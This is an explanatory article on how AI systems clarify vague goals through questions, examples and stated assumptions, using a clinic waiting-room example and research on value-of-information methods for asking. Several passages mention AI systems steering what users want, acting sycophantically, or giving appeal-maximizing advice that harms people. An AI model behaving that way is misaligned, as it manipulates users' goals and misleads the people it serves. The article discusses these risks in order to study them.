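# How AI systems clarify vague goals through conversation, and how they can misread or change them

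## Why goals arrive vague and what a specification adds

People often ask an AI system for something before they have worked out what they want. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. It can start work on its best guess, or it can first ask questions, show pictures or rough versions, and write down what it has understood, until the vague goal becomes a statement that someone can build from and check. Most of the basic ideas come from librarians, architects and planners, who did this for clients long before language models existed.

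The exchange can go wrong in two ways. In a misreading, the system acts on a goal the person does not have, but the person's own goal stays the same. In steering, the exchange changes what the person wants in a way they did not ask for or would not endorse. Steering is much harder to notice because people who have been steered may be delighted, whereas people who have been misread will usually complain.

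### The waiting room

A clinic manager who types "make our waiting room calmer" has made an underspecified request, meaning one that leaves open choices that will affect whether the manager is satisfied. Leaving out a detail the manager will never care about, such as the brand of screw for the shelves, does not make a request underspecified.

Some of the missing information is plain fact. The manager knows that the room seats 22, that the landlord forbids drilling into the outer wall and that most of the noise comes from the reception phone, but left all this out because it hardly seemed worth typing. Other facts are not yet known to anyone. For example, someone would have to count how many people are waiting at ten on a Monday.

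The manager also wants no piped music and wants to keep the fish tank, but didn't mention either preference. If asked, the manager would state both at once and would give the same answer next week.

On other matters the manager has no preference yet. They have never compared the calm of a pale, bare, quiet room to that of somebody's living room, with lamps and old armchairs. If asked which they wanted, they would probably give an answer, but they would be making it up on the spot.

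Some of the aims also conflict. Taking out chairs makes the room calmer but leaves people standing on Monday mornings. Switching off the radio makes it quieter but lets everyone hear what a patient tells the receptionist. The receptionists might like a glass screen, but a nervous patient would rather see a face. Understanding the manager's wishes better does not remove these conflicts. Somebody has to give something up, and it is not obvious that the manager alone should decide who.

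### What a specification is

A specification is a written statement of what a result must do or be, precise enough to check the result against. "Calmer" is not precise enough, because two people could disagree about whether the finished room was calmer and have no way to settle it. A specification for the clinic might ask for at least 18 seats, two of them with space for a wheelchair, and a desk placed so that nobody seated can make out what a patient says there. It might also require that the work involve no drilling in the outer wall, happen on Sundays and cost less than $6,000. Someone could check every item, for example by listening from the seats while a friend talks at the desk.

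Several of those items limit the work rather than describe the room. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report arguing that advanced AI could consist of many separate services with limited tasks, Drexler (2019) observes that conventional objectives have bounds on their purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. The manager's request supplies only a purpose. The missing limits matter little if the system can only give advice, but if it can also edit the appointment book, it might make the room calmer by canceling a third of Monday's appointments.

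A specification can be exact and still wrong. A room could meet every item on the clinic's list and patients could still find it bleak, because the list covers what is easy to measure and no longer includes "calm".

### Drawing out a preference, and forming one

Elicitation means drawing out a preference the person already holds. Preference construction means forming a preference during the conversation, where none was settled before. The dislike of piped music calls for elicitation. The system can ask about it directly, and its record of the answer is right or wrong depending on whether it matches the existing preference.

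The manager needs a different kind of help to choose between the bare room and the lamplit one. A direct question will still produce an answer, but the manager has no earlier preference for it to reflect, and psychologists' experiments have shown that such an answer may depend heavily on how the system phrases the question. The manager needs material to react to, such as two pictures, a visit to another clinic, or a warning about how armchairs affect the cleaning schedule. A night to think would probably help as well.

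The standard of success changes too. A system that elicits an existing preference should capture it accurately. A preference that does not exist yet can't be captured accurately, so the test has to be something like whether the manager would stand by the choice after learning how it came about and what the alternatives were. This test is less exact, and people will disagree about how to apply it. The two cases also look alike from outside, since "I'd like it lighter" may express a preference held for years or one that has just formed.

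For aims that conflict, Drexler suggests that advisory systems offer sets of options with different costs, benefits and risks, since human preferences may not reduce to any known or consistent formula. He would judge the sets by Pareto criteria, under which one option beats another outright if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Suppose layout A keeps 22 seats, costs $2,000 and leaves conversations at the desk audible from 11 of them. Layout B has 18 seats, costs $5,000 and makes the desk inaudible from all of them. Layout C has 18 seats, costs $5,500 and leaves the desk audible from four. B beats C outright, so the system can drop C without knowing the manager's priorities. Pareto criteria can't decide between A and B, because that depends on whether the added privacy is worth losing four seats and spending another $3,000. That choice should go back to a person.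 In an earlier talk under the same title, Drexler (2018) said of high-level decision makers that "they don't want a system guessing what they want."

### How people handled it before AI

Librarians met this problem early because many new readers at free public libraries had no idea how to use one. By 1876 eleven American states had 188 such libraries, according to the textbook chapter *History and Functions of Reference Service*. That year Samuel Swett Green, the librarian of Worcester, Massachusetts, told the first conference of the American Library Association that librarians should talk to the people who came in. Goldin (2026), in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer*, recounts that Green found scholars and people of standing confident enough to ask for what they wanted, while schoolchildren and "modest men in the humbler walks of life" needed encouragement. The reference interview grew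 out of this. In it, the librarian asks questions to find the need behind the reader's original question.

The classic analysis is Taylor's 1968 *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, which drew on taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with specialist librarians. It describes four levels through which a need passes. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person hasn't put into words, like the manager's dread of Monday mornings. The conscious need is a rambling description, such as the manager might give a colleague over lunch. The formalized need is a clear question, such as how to make a room this size less noisy and crowded. The compromised need is the question recast to suit whatever will answer it, as when the manager types "acoustic panels price" into a search box.

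People tend to arrive at the desk with the last of these, and a skilled librarian works back from it. Taylor found that librarians gather five kinds of information to do this: the subject, the purpose, the person's background, how the inquiry fits the library's files, and what sort of answer the person will accept. He thought purpose was probably the most critical, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. One inquirer asked only whether a certain place existed, and the request turned into a search on rat repellents. Another wanted a copy of *Aviation Week* but was working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation.

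One of the librarians told Taylor, "My function is to help him decide what it is he wants." Helping an inquirer decide goes further than eliciting what he already wants, and it can lead to changing his goal. Another interviewee described redefining the inquirer's problem to match the search strategy. Taylor picked up a comparison with chess, in which the librarian knows the rules and the inquirer does not, and noted that the negotiation changes the inquirer's picture of what the answer will look like. His evidence comes from interviews, and he said that quantitative data on the process did not exist.

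Later practice seems partly aimed at this danger. Goldin describes neutral questioning, a method that Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney published in 1986. The librarian asks about the person's situation and how they plan to use the answer, instead of guessing at the topic. In Dewdney's field research, users got more helpful answers from librarians trained in this method. The American Library Association, in its current guidelines from 2023, also advises librarians to restate the question and get confirmation. Writing the question down is no substitute for confirming it. One of Taylor's interviewees complained that "the fact that they write the question doesn't help one bit," because writing brings no feedback.

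The reference interview assumes that there is a need to work back to. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that many public problems have no fixed need behind them. They called these problems wicked, in contrast to tame ones such as solving an equation. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no clear point at which the work is finished, and its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Rittel and Webber also claimed that the information a planner needs depends on the solution the planner has in mind. To hang acoustic panels, the clinic must measure how long sound lingers in the room, but to space out appointments, it must find out how late patients tend to run. Anyone writing a complete questionnaire in advance would have to foresee every possible remedy. The waiting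 room is a milder case than the problems Rittel and Webber had in mind, such as freeways, because the manager can repaint a wall to see whether it helps, whereas nobody can build a freeway just to see how it works.

Donald Schön saw the same thing in a design lesson. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), a student, Petra, cannot fit a school to an awkward slope. Her teacher, Quist, sketches a geometry over the site, sees what follows from it, likes some of the consequences, and revises both the plan and his idea of the task. Schön called this a conversation with the situation. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross tested a related idea in 2001 by recording nine experienced industrial designers who thought aloud while designing a litter system for Dutch trains. The designers worked on the problem and the solution together. A partial solution changed how they saw the problem, which suggested another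 partial solution, and so on, a pattern Dorst and Cross called co-evolution. The study covered only nine professionals on one task, and a clinic manager may not be able to read a sketch as Quist does. Still, the finding fits Rittel and Webber's argument well, and it suggests that a system that asks all its questions before showing anything will miss preferences that only a draft would bring out.

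### The hope and the worry

"Knowing what to want is a skill," writes Patrick Hebron in *An All-Around Better Horse*, an essay on AI and design. Hebron hopes for "a direct democracy of innovation", in which people make things for themselves instead of waiting for a Henry Ford or a Steve Jobs to decide what they want. Hebron thinks a tool for this must both break a goal into parts and teach the person enough about the field to have worthwhile goals in it. Drexler had proposed a similar service in 2019, listing "interactive questioning and explanation of design options" among the resources for guiding AI design work, but gave no procedure for it. In *Imagining a Future of Designing with AI*, Vaithilingam, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) want the system to challenge the user more. Ideally, it would "push back" and negotiate, mostly over the basic concept and hardly at all over routine details. This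 remains a proposal, supported only by research on conflict in human teams and a fictional story about a child designing a game.

The same writers raise most of the worries. Vaithilingam and colleagues complain that the most popular AI models are "trained to be subservient and sycophantic", and they cite findings that chat models presume a shared understanding without working to establish one. They add that people rarely have a coherent plan that they only need to communicate, though much intent-guessing software assumes they do. Drexler warns that "systems that provide what people think they want can have adverse outcomes", and he expects competition to make this worse. If developers prosper according to demand for their systems' output, then "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful", much as the most widely shared news is often false.

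### The exchange, step by step

Put in order, the exchange runs roughly as follows, though the design research suggests that people will often jump back to an earlier step.

1. The request arrives, and the system works out which of the open choices matter to the result.
2. The system decides whether to ask a clarifying question, which is a question about the person's aim before or during the work. Questions cost time, so each should have some value of information: the best result the system can expect to achieve should be better once it has the answer. A question about screws has none.
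3. It elicits what the manager already knows and prefers, and helps the manager form a view on what is still unsettled. Steering becomes a live risk here.
4. Where words do not get far, it shows images, sketches or a working prototype, and the manager reacts.
5. It writes the answers down as a specification, including the limits on cost and on what it may touch.
6. It gives a read-back, showing the manager what it has understood, for correction, before it acts. This is the last cheap chance to catch a misreading.
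7. It does the work, and someone checks the result against the specification. The manager also sits in the room for a while on a Monday morning, in case the specification left something out.

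## Deciding whether to ask, and what

A system asked to "make our waiting room calmer" could ask the clinic's manager about the budget, the radio, the landlord and hundreds of other things. Most of the answers wouldn't change what it does, and answering takes the manager's time. Decision theory offers a way to choose questions by estimating each one's value of information and comparing it with the trouble of asking.

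### The formula and the waiting room

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the value of a question as

> V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, and o is the person's answer. A possible result, such as a finished room, is y, and its utility U(y) is a number for how good that result would be for this person. E means the expected value, an average over everything the system is unsure about, weighted by how likely each possibility is. The operator max_y selects the result with the highest expected value.

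The part after the minus sign describes a system that acts now, doing the best it can with what it knows. The part before it describes a system that asks first and then picks the best result given the answer. E_o averages over the possible answers according to how likely each one is. The system gains only because it can choose after hearing the answer, so if it would choose the same thing whatever the person said, the two parts are equal and the question is worth nothing.

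Suppose the clinic can afford one remedy. The system estimates a 60% chance that the problem is noise and a 40% chance that it is not knowing how long the wait will be. Sound panels would help a lot in the first case, and a screen showing waiting times would help a lot in the second.

| | Noise (0.6) | Unknown wait (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound panels | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Waiting-time display | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

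If the system doesn't ask, it should choose the panels, which have an expected value of 6.8. If it asks which problem it is and gets a truthful answer, it will choose the panels 60% of the time, for a value of 10, and the display 40% of the time, for a value of 9. That averages 9.6, so the question is worth 2.8. All of the gain comes from cases where the answer changes the plan.

The manager may not know which problem is the real one, though, perhaps because the manager's office is at the back of the building. Suppose the answer is wrong 20% of the time, whichever problem is real. If the manager says "noise", the system should put the chance of noise at about 86%, which gives the panels an expected value of 8.86. If the manager says "the wait", it should put the chance of noise at 27%, which gives the display an expected value of 7.36. The average, weighted by how often each answer comes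 up, is 8.2, so the question is worth 1.4, half as much as before. At an error rate of 40%, the question is worth nothing, because the answer would shift the probabilities a little but never enough to make another remedy better.

Now suppose the system asks what color the manager would like the walls. It thinks green and blue are equally likely, and the answer settles which. But the job doesn't include painting, so the system buys the panels either way and the expected value stays at 6.8. The question is therefore worth zero, even though it removed uncertainty. If the job did include painting, the same question might be worth a good deal.

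### Thresholds, and questions that only pay together

The idea is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask, traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Horvitz applied the same kind of reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His system, LookOut, read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment.

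Each of these options has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not. For example, acting might score 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, staying quiet 0.3 and 1, and asking 0.9 and 0.8. Asking never scores highest, but it scores well in both cases. With these numbers, the system should stay quiet when the probability that the user wants the service is below 25%, ask between 25% and 89%, and act above that. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted action does more harm, so the system should be surer before it acts. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds.

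LookOut had to infer only whether a user wanted one particular service. A system that makes recommendations often has more to learn, because it doesn't know how much the user values each possible outcome. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska et al., 2000) proposed asking whichever question has the highest value of information, recalculating after each answer, and stopping once the expected loss from making a recommendation falls below a set level. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) adopted the principle that a question is worth asking if its expected value outweighs its drawbacks, including the mental burden on the user. It also showed that judging questions one at a time can lead to poor choices.

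The clinic example illustrates this too. Suppose the best ordinary remedy is worth 6. Texting patients when their turn is near, so that they can wait elsewhere, would be worth 10 if the booking software can send texts and most patients would read them, and 0 otherwise. The system gives each condition a 50% chance. Learning that the software can send texts raises the expected value of texting from 2.5 to 5, which is still below 6, so that question alone is worth nothing. The same is true of the question about patients. Asking both gives the system a one in four chance of finding an option that is better by 4, so the pair is worth 1, but a system that looks only one question ahead would ask neither.

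Boutilier's remedy was to plan the whole series as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a mathematical model of successive choices by a decision maker who cannot see everything that matters. Here, the user's values are hidden. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, even with simple yes-or-no questions, so Boutilier used approximations. Most of the methods below plan only one step ahead.

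### Estimating the value in practice

To build the table for the clinic, a system would need a list of things the manager might mean, a probability for each, and a sense of how well each remedy would serve each meaning. No real system would have those probabilities and utilities, and researchers have tried several ways to do without some of this information.

One common substitute is expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the person's goal. It requires probabilities but no utilities. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the clinic example, the color question would remove 1 bit and the noise question 0.97, so information gain ranks the color question slightly higher even though it is worthless. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026)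 makes the same objection in general terms, that the measure ignores how well the task turns out.

The objection is weaker if the goal includes only what matters to the task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to question the user on behalf of an agent, a system that takes actions such as looking up orders. They rewarded each question by how much it and its answer raised the probability the model assigned to the written text of the user's true goal. Asking about a color preference that isn't in that text would earn little. The simulated user, a language model playing the customer, had to be strict, because a generous one gave away the goal in reply to vague questions, which would have taught the model to ask them.

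Across five agents, this raised the success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps on average. The choice of reward seems to matter. In the same study, the agent completed 15.4% of the tasks with no questions, 14.9% with an untrained questioner, and 13.2% with one trained to score well with a model that rated the quality of questions. With a questioner trained on information gain, it completed 17.8%, and this questioner asked fewer questions than the other two. The test had only 165 tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they fit the idea that poor questions can be worse than none.

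An approach that takes less computation is to have the agent report how unsure it is. But a single confidence score doesn't separate different reasons for being unsure. An agent that is unsure because forty similar panels are on sale should compare them carefully, while one that doesn't know whether the manager's problem is noise should ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore has the agent give two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seems. If the second number reaches a threshold, the agent asks.

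Uncertainty is traditionally divided into the kind that more information could remove and the kind it couldn't. Matsnev follows earlier critics who think this division breaks down in conversation, because which kind a user's meaning falls under depends on whether the system can ask. In tests where half of the tasks were deliberately vague, the two-number method did better than two methods that use a single score. On simulated household tasks, it scored 73% higher than one and 36% higher than the other on a measure combining the share of vague requests the agent caught with the share of its questions that were warranted. The method needs no training and works on models whose internals are inaccessible. But it doesn't measure whether a missing detail is worth having, so a request that omits the wall color counts as incomplete in the same sense as one that omits the cause of the trouble.

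*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a training method that measures the effect of a user's answer more directly. Suppose a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table lists both 2018 and 2019. The model asks which period the user means, and the user says 2019. A second model, kept fixed during training, then estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation. The reward for the question is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities. It is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the reply. A question such as "Could you provide more context?" receives almost no reward if the user just repeats the request.

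This reward applies only to questions the model asks, so Li and colleagues add another for deciding when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request without asking. Without this second reward, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% for the full method. Without the counterfactual reward, it still asked about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. Accuracy after a question also fell by more than half when the model in training scored its own questions, instead of a fixed model scoring them.

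The full method also asked questions about 26% of the clear requests. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the same share holds in the test set, about three in five of the model's questions were about requests that were already clear. The method also needs a known correct answer for every training example and a label for whether the request is ambiguous. These are available for questions about financial tables, but nobody has them for requests about waiting rooms.

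The most direct approach is to compute the formula by simulation. In REVOIR, a system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each one, the model simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the weights, and scores the best action it could then take. On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a version that always asked. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar calculation matched or beat hand-tuned rules on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, with the largest gains where asking carried a high penalty. Both methods depend on the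 model's guesses about people. If those guesses don't include the possibility that patients are upset about the wait, the model will assign no value to a question about waiting.

### Training a model to recover hidden details

M R and colleagues avoid guessing what the user wants by starting from a complete description and hiding part of it. They took long descriptions of photographs, and a language model broke each one into 20 to 45 details. Their program hid 1 to 15 of these, choosing the more important ones more often, and a model wrote a short, natural request from the rest. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby, but leaves out that the sign shows a black horse and buggy.

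The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. It questioned a simulated user that had the full description but was told to volunteer nothing. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that another model found in it. During training, the assistant attempted each request 32 times, and each update favored whatever the better attempts had done. A detail that was easy to guess from the request tended to raise the scores of all 32 attempts, so guessing it earned little credit.

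Each question's value is the expected result after the answer minus the expected result before it. When these values are added up over a conversation, the middle terms cancel, leaving the result at the end minus the result from the request alone. The questions can't change that starting result, so raising the final score raises their total value, provided the assistant uses the answers well when it writes the description. This is why the reward can stand in for the formula. But the score is a crude measure of utility. In training, the spacing of the two birds counted as much as the horse and buggy. The researchers found that weighting the details by importance changed none of their comparisons, but those weights came from a language model, without input from anyone who wanted the picture.

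On 78 new descriptions, when a patient simulated user answered one question for each hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. When they could not ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so training had made the assistant better at asking questions but not at guessing.

M R and colleagues also trained a version on impatient simulated users, who stop answering at an unpredictable point. The researchers expected this version to learn to ask the most valuable questions first, but it didn't clearly do so. Even with impatient users, it recovered slightly less than the version trained on patient ones (65.9% against 69.1%).

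The assistant was also poor at deciding when to stop asking. When it could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details, it usually stopped too early, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on average. This isn't very surprising, since in training it always asked one question per hidden detail unless the user gave up first, so it had never practiced deciding when to stop.

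An audit of the simulated user's answers found that it almost never volunteered information, which suggests that the assistant earned its score by asking. But many of the assistant's questions were broad, and 31% of the answers contained two or more hidden details. A broad question such as "What should be included in the background?" is efficient if the person is willing to write a paragraph in reply.

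The researchers then ran a preregistered study, recording their plan before they collected the data. Each of the 76 participants did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, in random order, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The system then made a single image.

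The trained assistant produced better matches. On a measure of similarity between images, its questions improved the picture by 0.016 over what the first prompt alone would have given, against 0.0085 with the untrained assistant. For the written descriptions, the gains were 0.035 and 0.018. The trained assistant's gains were roughly twice as large, but they are small on a scale that runs up to 1, and it is hard to know how much difference a person would see. With the trained assistant, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90, and a round took 440 seconds instead of 534. But after statistical adjustment, its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, and a whole conversation ran to 267 words instead of 195. The study did not measure how tiring participants found the conversations.

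The advantage was not significant in rounds with no answers or only one, but it was clear in rounds with three to five, which again suggests that the questions caused it. The team slightly relaxed its planned time limit, which affected three participants. A bigger limitation, which M R and colleagues acknowledge, is that participants could see the photograph throughout. They knew exactly what they wanted and could look up any answer, whereas the clinic manager has no photograph of a calm waiting room.

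### The price of an interruption

The reward in that experiment did not penalize questions, so the assistant had no reason to keep them short or leave out the less useful ones. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each question. The penalty is 1 unit of the user's attention, plus up to 1 more if the question is hard to read and up to 1 more if it was avoidable, for example because the user had already answered it or the agent could have looked it up. A language model does the scoring. The agent's utility is its success at the task minus the total penalty, which is weighted by how highly the user values their attention. To test the measure, the researchers showed people pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When people saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the measure 75% of the time.

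Zhang and colleagues then tested caps on the number of questions with eight models in simulated customer service. Without a cap, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Caps of one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. Having the agent check each proposed question against a record of earlier answers reduced the demand on attention by another 13%, with little further loss of reward. Models that asked more questions did not benefit more from asking.

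A rule adapted from Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method did badly in these tests. It used slightly more attention than setting no limit and earned slightly less reward. The adapted rule compares information gain with a cost threshold, so it may share the weakness that the wall-color question exposes. A crude cap does not depend on such estimates, so it seems sensible to use both, with the cap limiting the damage when the estimates are poor.

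How much a question disrupts someone also depends on when it is asked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites experiments from 2004 and 2008 showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their work and how long they take to recover. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long email than a short one before accepting help with it, so he had LookOut wait longer when the email was long. A question worth asking at one time may therefore not be worth asking at another. The answer also usually becomes less useful as the work goes on. Once the panels are on the wall, learning that the problem was the wait won't recover the money spent on them.

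### Asking first, or acting on a stated assumption

The system can also state its guess openly instead of asking or guessing silently. For example, it can draw up a plan for sound panels and write at the top, "I have assumed that the main problem is noise. Tell me if it isn't." Some designers prefer this to a round of questions, while others think it makes mistakes more likely. The same calculation can be used to evaluate this option.

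Suppose that answering a question subtracts 1 unit of value for the manager, and that reading a wrong plan, correcting it and waiting for a new one subtracts 1.5. Asking gives 9.6 − 1 = 8.6. With the stated assumption, the manager has to do something only in the 40% of cases where the assumption is wrong, so the expected value is 9.6 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 9.0. Stating the assumption is therefore better, even though a correction subtracts more than a question does, and it stays better until a correction subtracts 2.5 times as much. Correcting a draft may well fall below that threshold, but taking down panels that are already on the wall won't.

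This calculation assumes that the manager notices the mistake. If the manager catches only half of the wrong assumptions, the expected value falls to 7.9 and asking is better. If the manager catches none, it falls to 6.8, the same as guessing silently. With these numbers, the manager would have to catch slightly more than four in five wrong assumptions for this approach to be better than asking.

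REVOIR makes this comparison explicitly. Its estimate of the value of acting without asking includes the chance that the user will correct the result, the effort that correction takes, and the value of a second attempt. When corrections took little effort, it often estimated no advantage from asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier training methods generally assume the conversation ends when the assistant gives its answer. That assumption treats a wrong guess as final and so overstates the value of questions. Asking every time can also lower performance. When Li and colleagues tested a rule that asks a question before every answer, it scored 0.177, compared with 0.312 for the same model answering immediately.

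M R and colleagues lean toward having the model ask the user. They argue that when a request leaves something open, the model fills the gap from its own habits or from whatever it happens to come across. They cite an experiment in which models shopping among products with matched prices and ratings were easy to nudge, but much less so when given an explicit profile of the user. In their own study, participants could look at the photograph for as long as they liked and still left out details that mattered. This is another reason to ask, because people who don't notice a gap in their own request may not notice the assumption that fills it.

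Horvitz designed LookOut to do part of a task when it was unsure of the rest. If an email didn't make the day of a meeting clear, the system opened the calendar to the likely week and let the user pick the day. Doing less, but doing it correctly, reduces the harm from a wrong guess. Similarly, the clinic's system might suggest borrowing two panels for a week before buying any.

So which side is right depends mostly on how much effort a correction takes and how often people notice that they need to make one. The first is often easy to judge in advance. There is much less evidence about the second, because REVOIR's simulated users checked every result against what they wanted, whereas a busy manager might read only the first line. Until someone measures this with real people, the safer policy is to state assumptions when the work is easy to undo and to ask when it isn't.

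Asking may also help people work out what they want, a benefit the formula leaves out. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, Tix (2024) had people request short documents and compare a version written after follow-up questions with one written from the request alone. People tended to prefer the version written after questions, and they valued thought-provoking questions more than ones that only gathered facts. The formula assumes U(y) is settled before the conversation begins, so it can't be used to calculate the value of asking a manager who has no preference yet.

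## Helping people who do not yet know what they want

A question can't draw out a preference that doesn't exist. If a system asks a clinic manager to choose between a bare waiting room and a lamplit one, the manager may say "I'm not sure" or invent an answer that the system will probably treat as a settled preference.

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from writing. Someone asks an assistant for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The draft's neutral, formal tone feels wrong, so the person suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what type of unique tone, but the person has no idea. The next draft is too emotional, and a toned-down version is too distant. Several turns later, the person realizes that they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained. The rejected drafts helped where the clarifying question had not, because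 each showed a way the essay could go too far.

People can often recognize what they like when they could not have named it. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested this with 16 writers. The program has a language model write the same piece many times, finds the one to three ways the versions differ most, and turns each into a labeled slider beside the draft. The writers found the sliders useful, and all but one said they would not have thought to ask for those changes. They also reported less effort and frustration than when they could only type instructions. The study is small and, like most research on this subject, leaves unclear whether a writer who moved a slider toward "warmer" already wanted warmth or got the idea from the slider.

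### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that most AI agents treat everyone as an expert who can answer any question about what they want. They offer COPREF (for "co-constructed preferences"), a model of the non-expert user. In one of their examples, a novice hiker buying boots can state a size, a price and a color, but can't answer a question about lug depth (the depth of the tread on the sole) because the hiker has never heard of it.

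In COPREF, items have a set of features, F, and the person has a hidden target item, x*, whose value for each feature is the one the person prefers. The preference state, S_t, is the subset of features about which the person has formed preferences by turn t. For an expert, S_t equals F from the start. For the hiker, it begins with three features and grows only if the agent helps. The preference state limits both what the hiker can tell the agent and how well the hiker can judge the boots the agent recommends.

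The kind of help people need depends on the feature they are trying to judge. Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from 1970s economics between search, experience and credence features, which differ in what a buyer needs in order to judge them.

| Kind of feature | What the person needs | What the agent can do | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Ask a question | The budget |
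| Experience | To see real options | Show examples | Bare or lamplit |
| Credence | Technical knowledge | Explain | How much sound the ceiling tiles should absorb |

Questions work only for search features, for which examples and explanations also work. When the agent's message mentions a feature in a way that suits its kind, the feature becomes part of the preference state. Asking the manager how absorbent the tiles should be would achieve nothing until someone explained what the ratings mean for a conversation at the desk.

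To check the model against real people, Saracay and colleagues gave 25 people an online form about buying a sweater, with questions on ten features, including price, neckline and material. For each feature, people could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for examples on some features and explanations on others. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. For every feature except gender, the kind of help people wanted varied from one person to the next, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

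These percentages are easy to overinterpret. A preference counted as "unlocked" if the person typed something into the box, and nobody checked whether they would have typed the same thing a week later or liked the resulting sweater. There was no comparison group that saw the question a second time without help. Everyone received the kind of help they had asked for, so the study can't show whether examples would have failed people who wanted an explanation. The participants were mostly young and recruited by word of mouth. Still, shoppers got stuck on plain questions about something as familiar as a sweater, and they said so when the form gave them a way to. An AI system could easily offer the same option by adding "I'm not sure, show me some" to its questions.

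### Shopping with a user who is still learning

Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a standard test of how well an agent can help a COPREF user shop for clothes, films or books. Each of the 300 simulated users stands for a real customer, and the hidden target is the last thing that customer bought or rated highly. The user starts with a few preferences. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalog of between 27,000 and 39,000 items, and writes a report recommending five of them. The user then picks one based only on the preferences formed so far. The agent and user succeed if the user picks the target.

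Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to work through conversation. None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time through conversation in any catalog, and the best result for books was 20%.

Part of this drop might occur only because five turns are too few to convey dozens of preferences. A second version of the test helps check this, because in it a question was enough to reveal any preference. GPT-5.2's score fell from 57.0% in that version to 27.7% in the full one, where some preferences took more than a question to reveal.

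The agents failed in two ways. Some wrote reports that left out or misdescribed features, so the user couldn't recognize the target even when it was among the five items. For four of the five models, though, the larger problem was that the user learned too little from the conversation. No model brought out more than 54% of a user's preferences, on average, in any catalog, so both the agent's search and the user's choice relied on incomplete information. When the simulated users had complete descriptions and a full set of preferences, they picked the target more often than the agents ranked it first.

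In the transcripts, none of the models explained a technical feature without being asked, even though their instructions included a summary of the search, experience and credence theory. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the user had already made clear. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about an item and the model only repeated features the user already knew about. When the researchers replaced that model's descriptions with full lists of features, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Such lists would be tedious to read, but the gain suggests that an agent's success depends a good deal on how it describes its examples.

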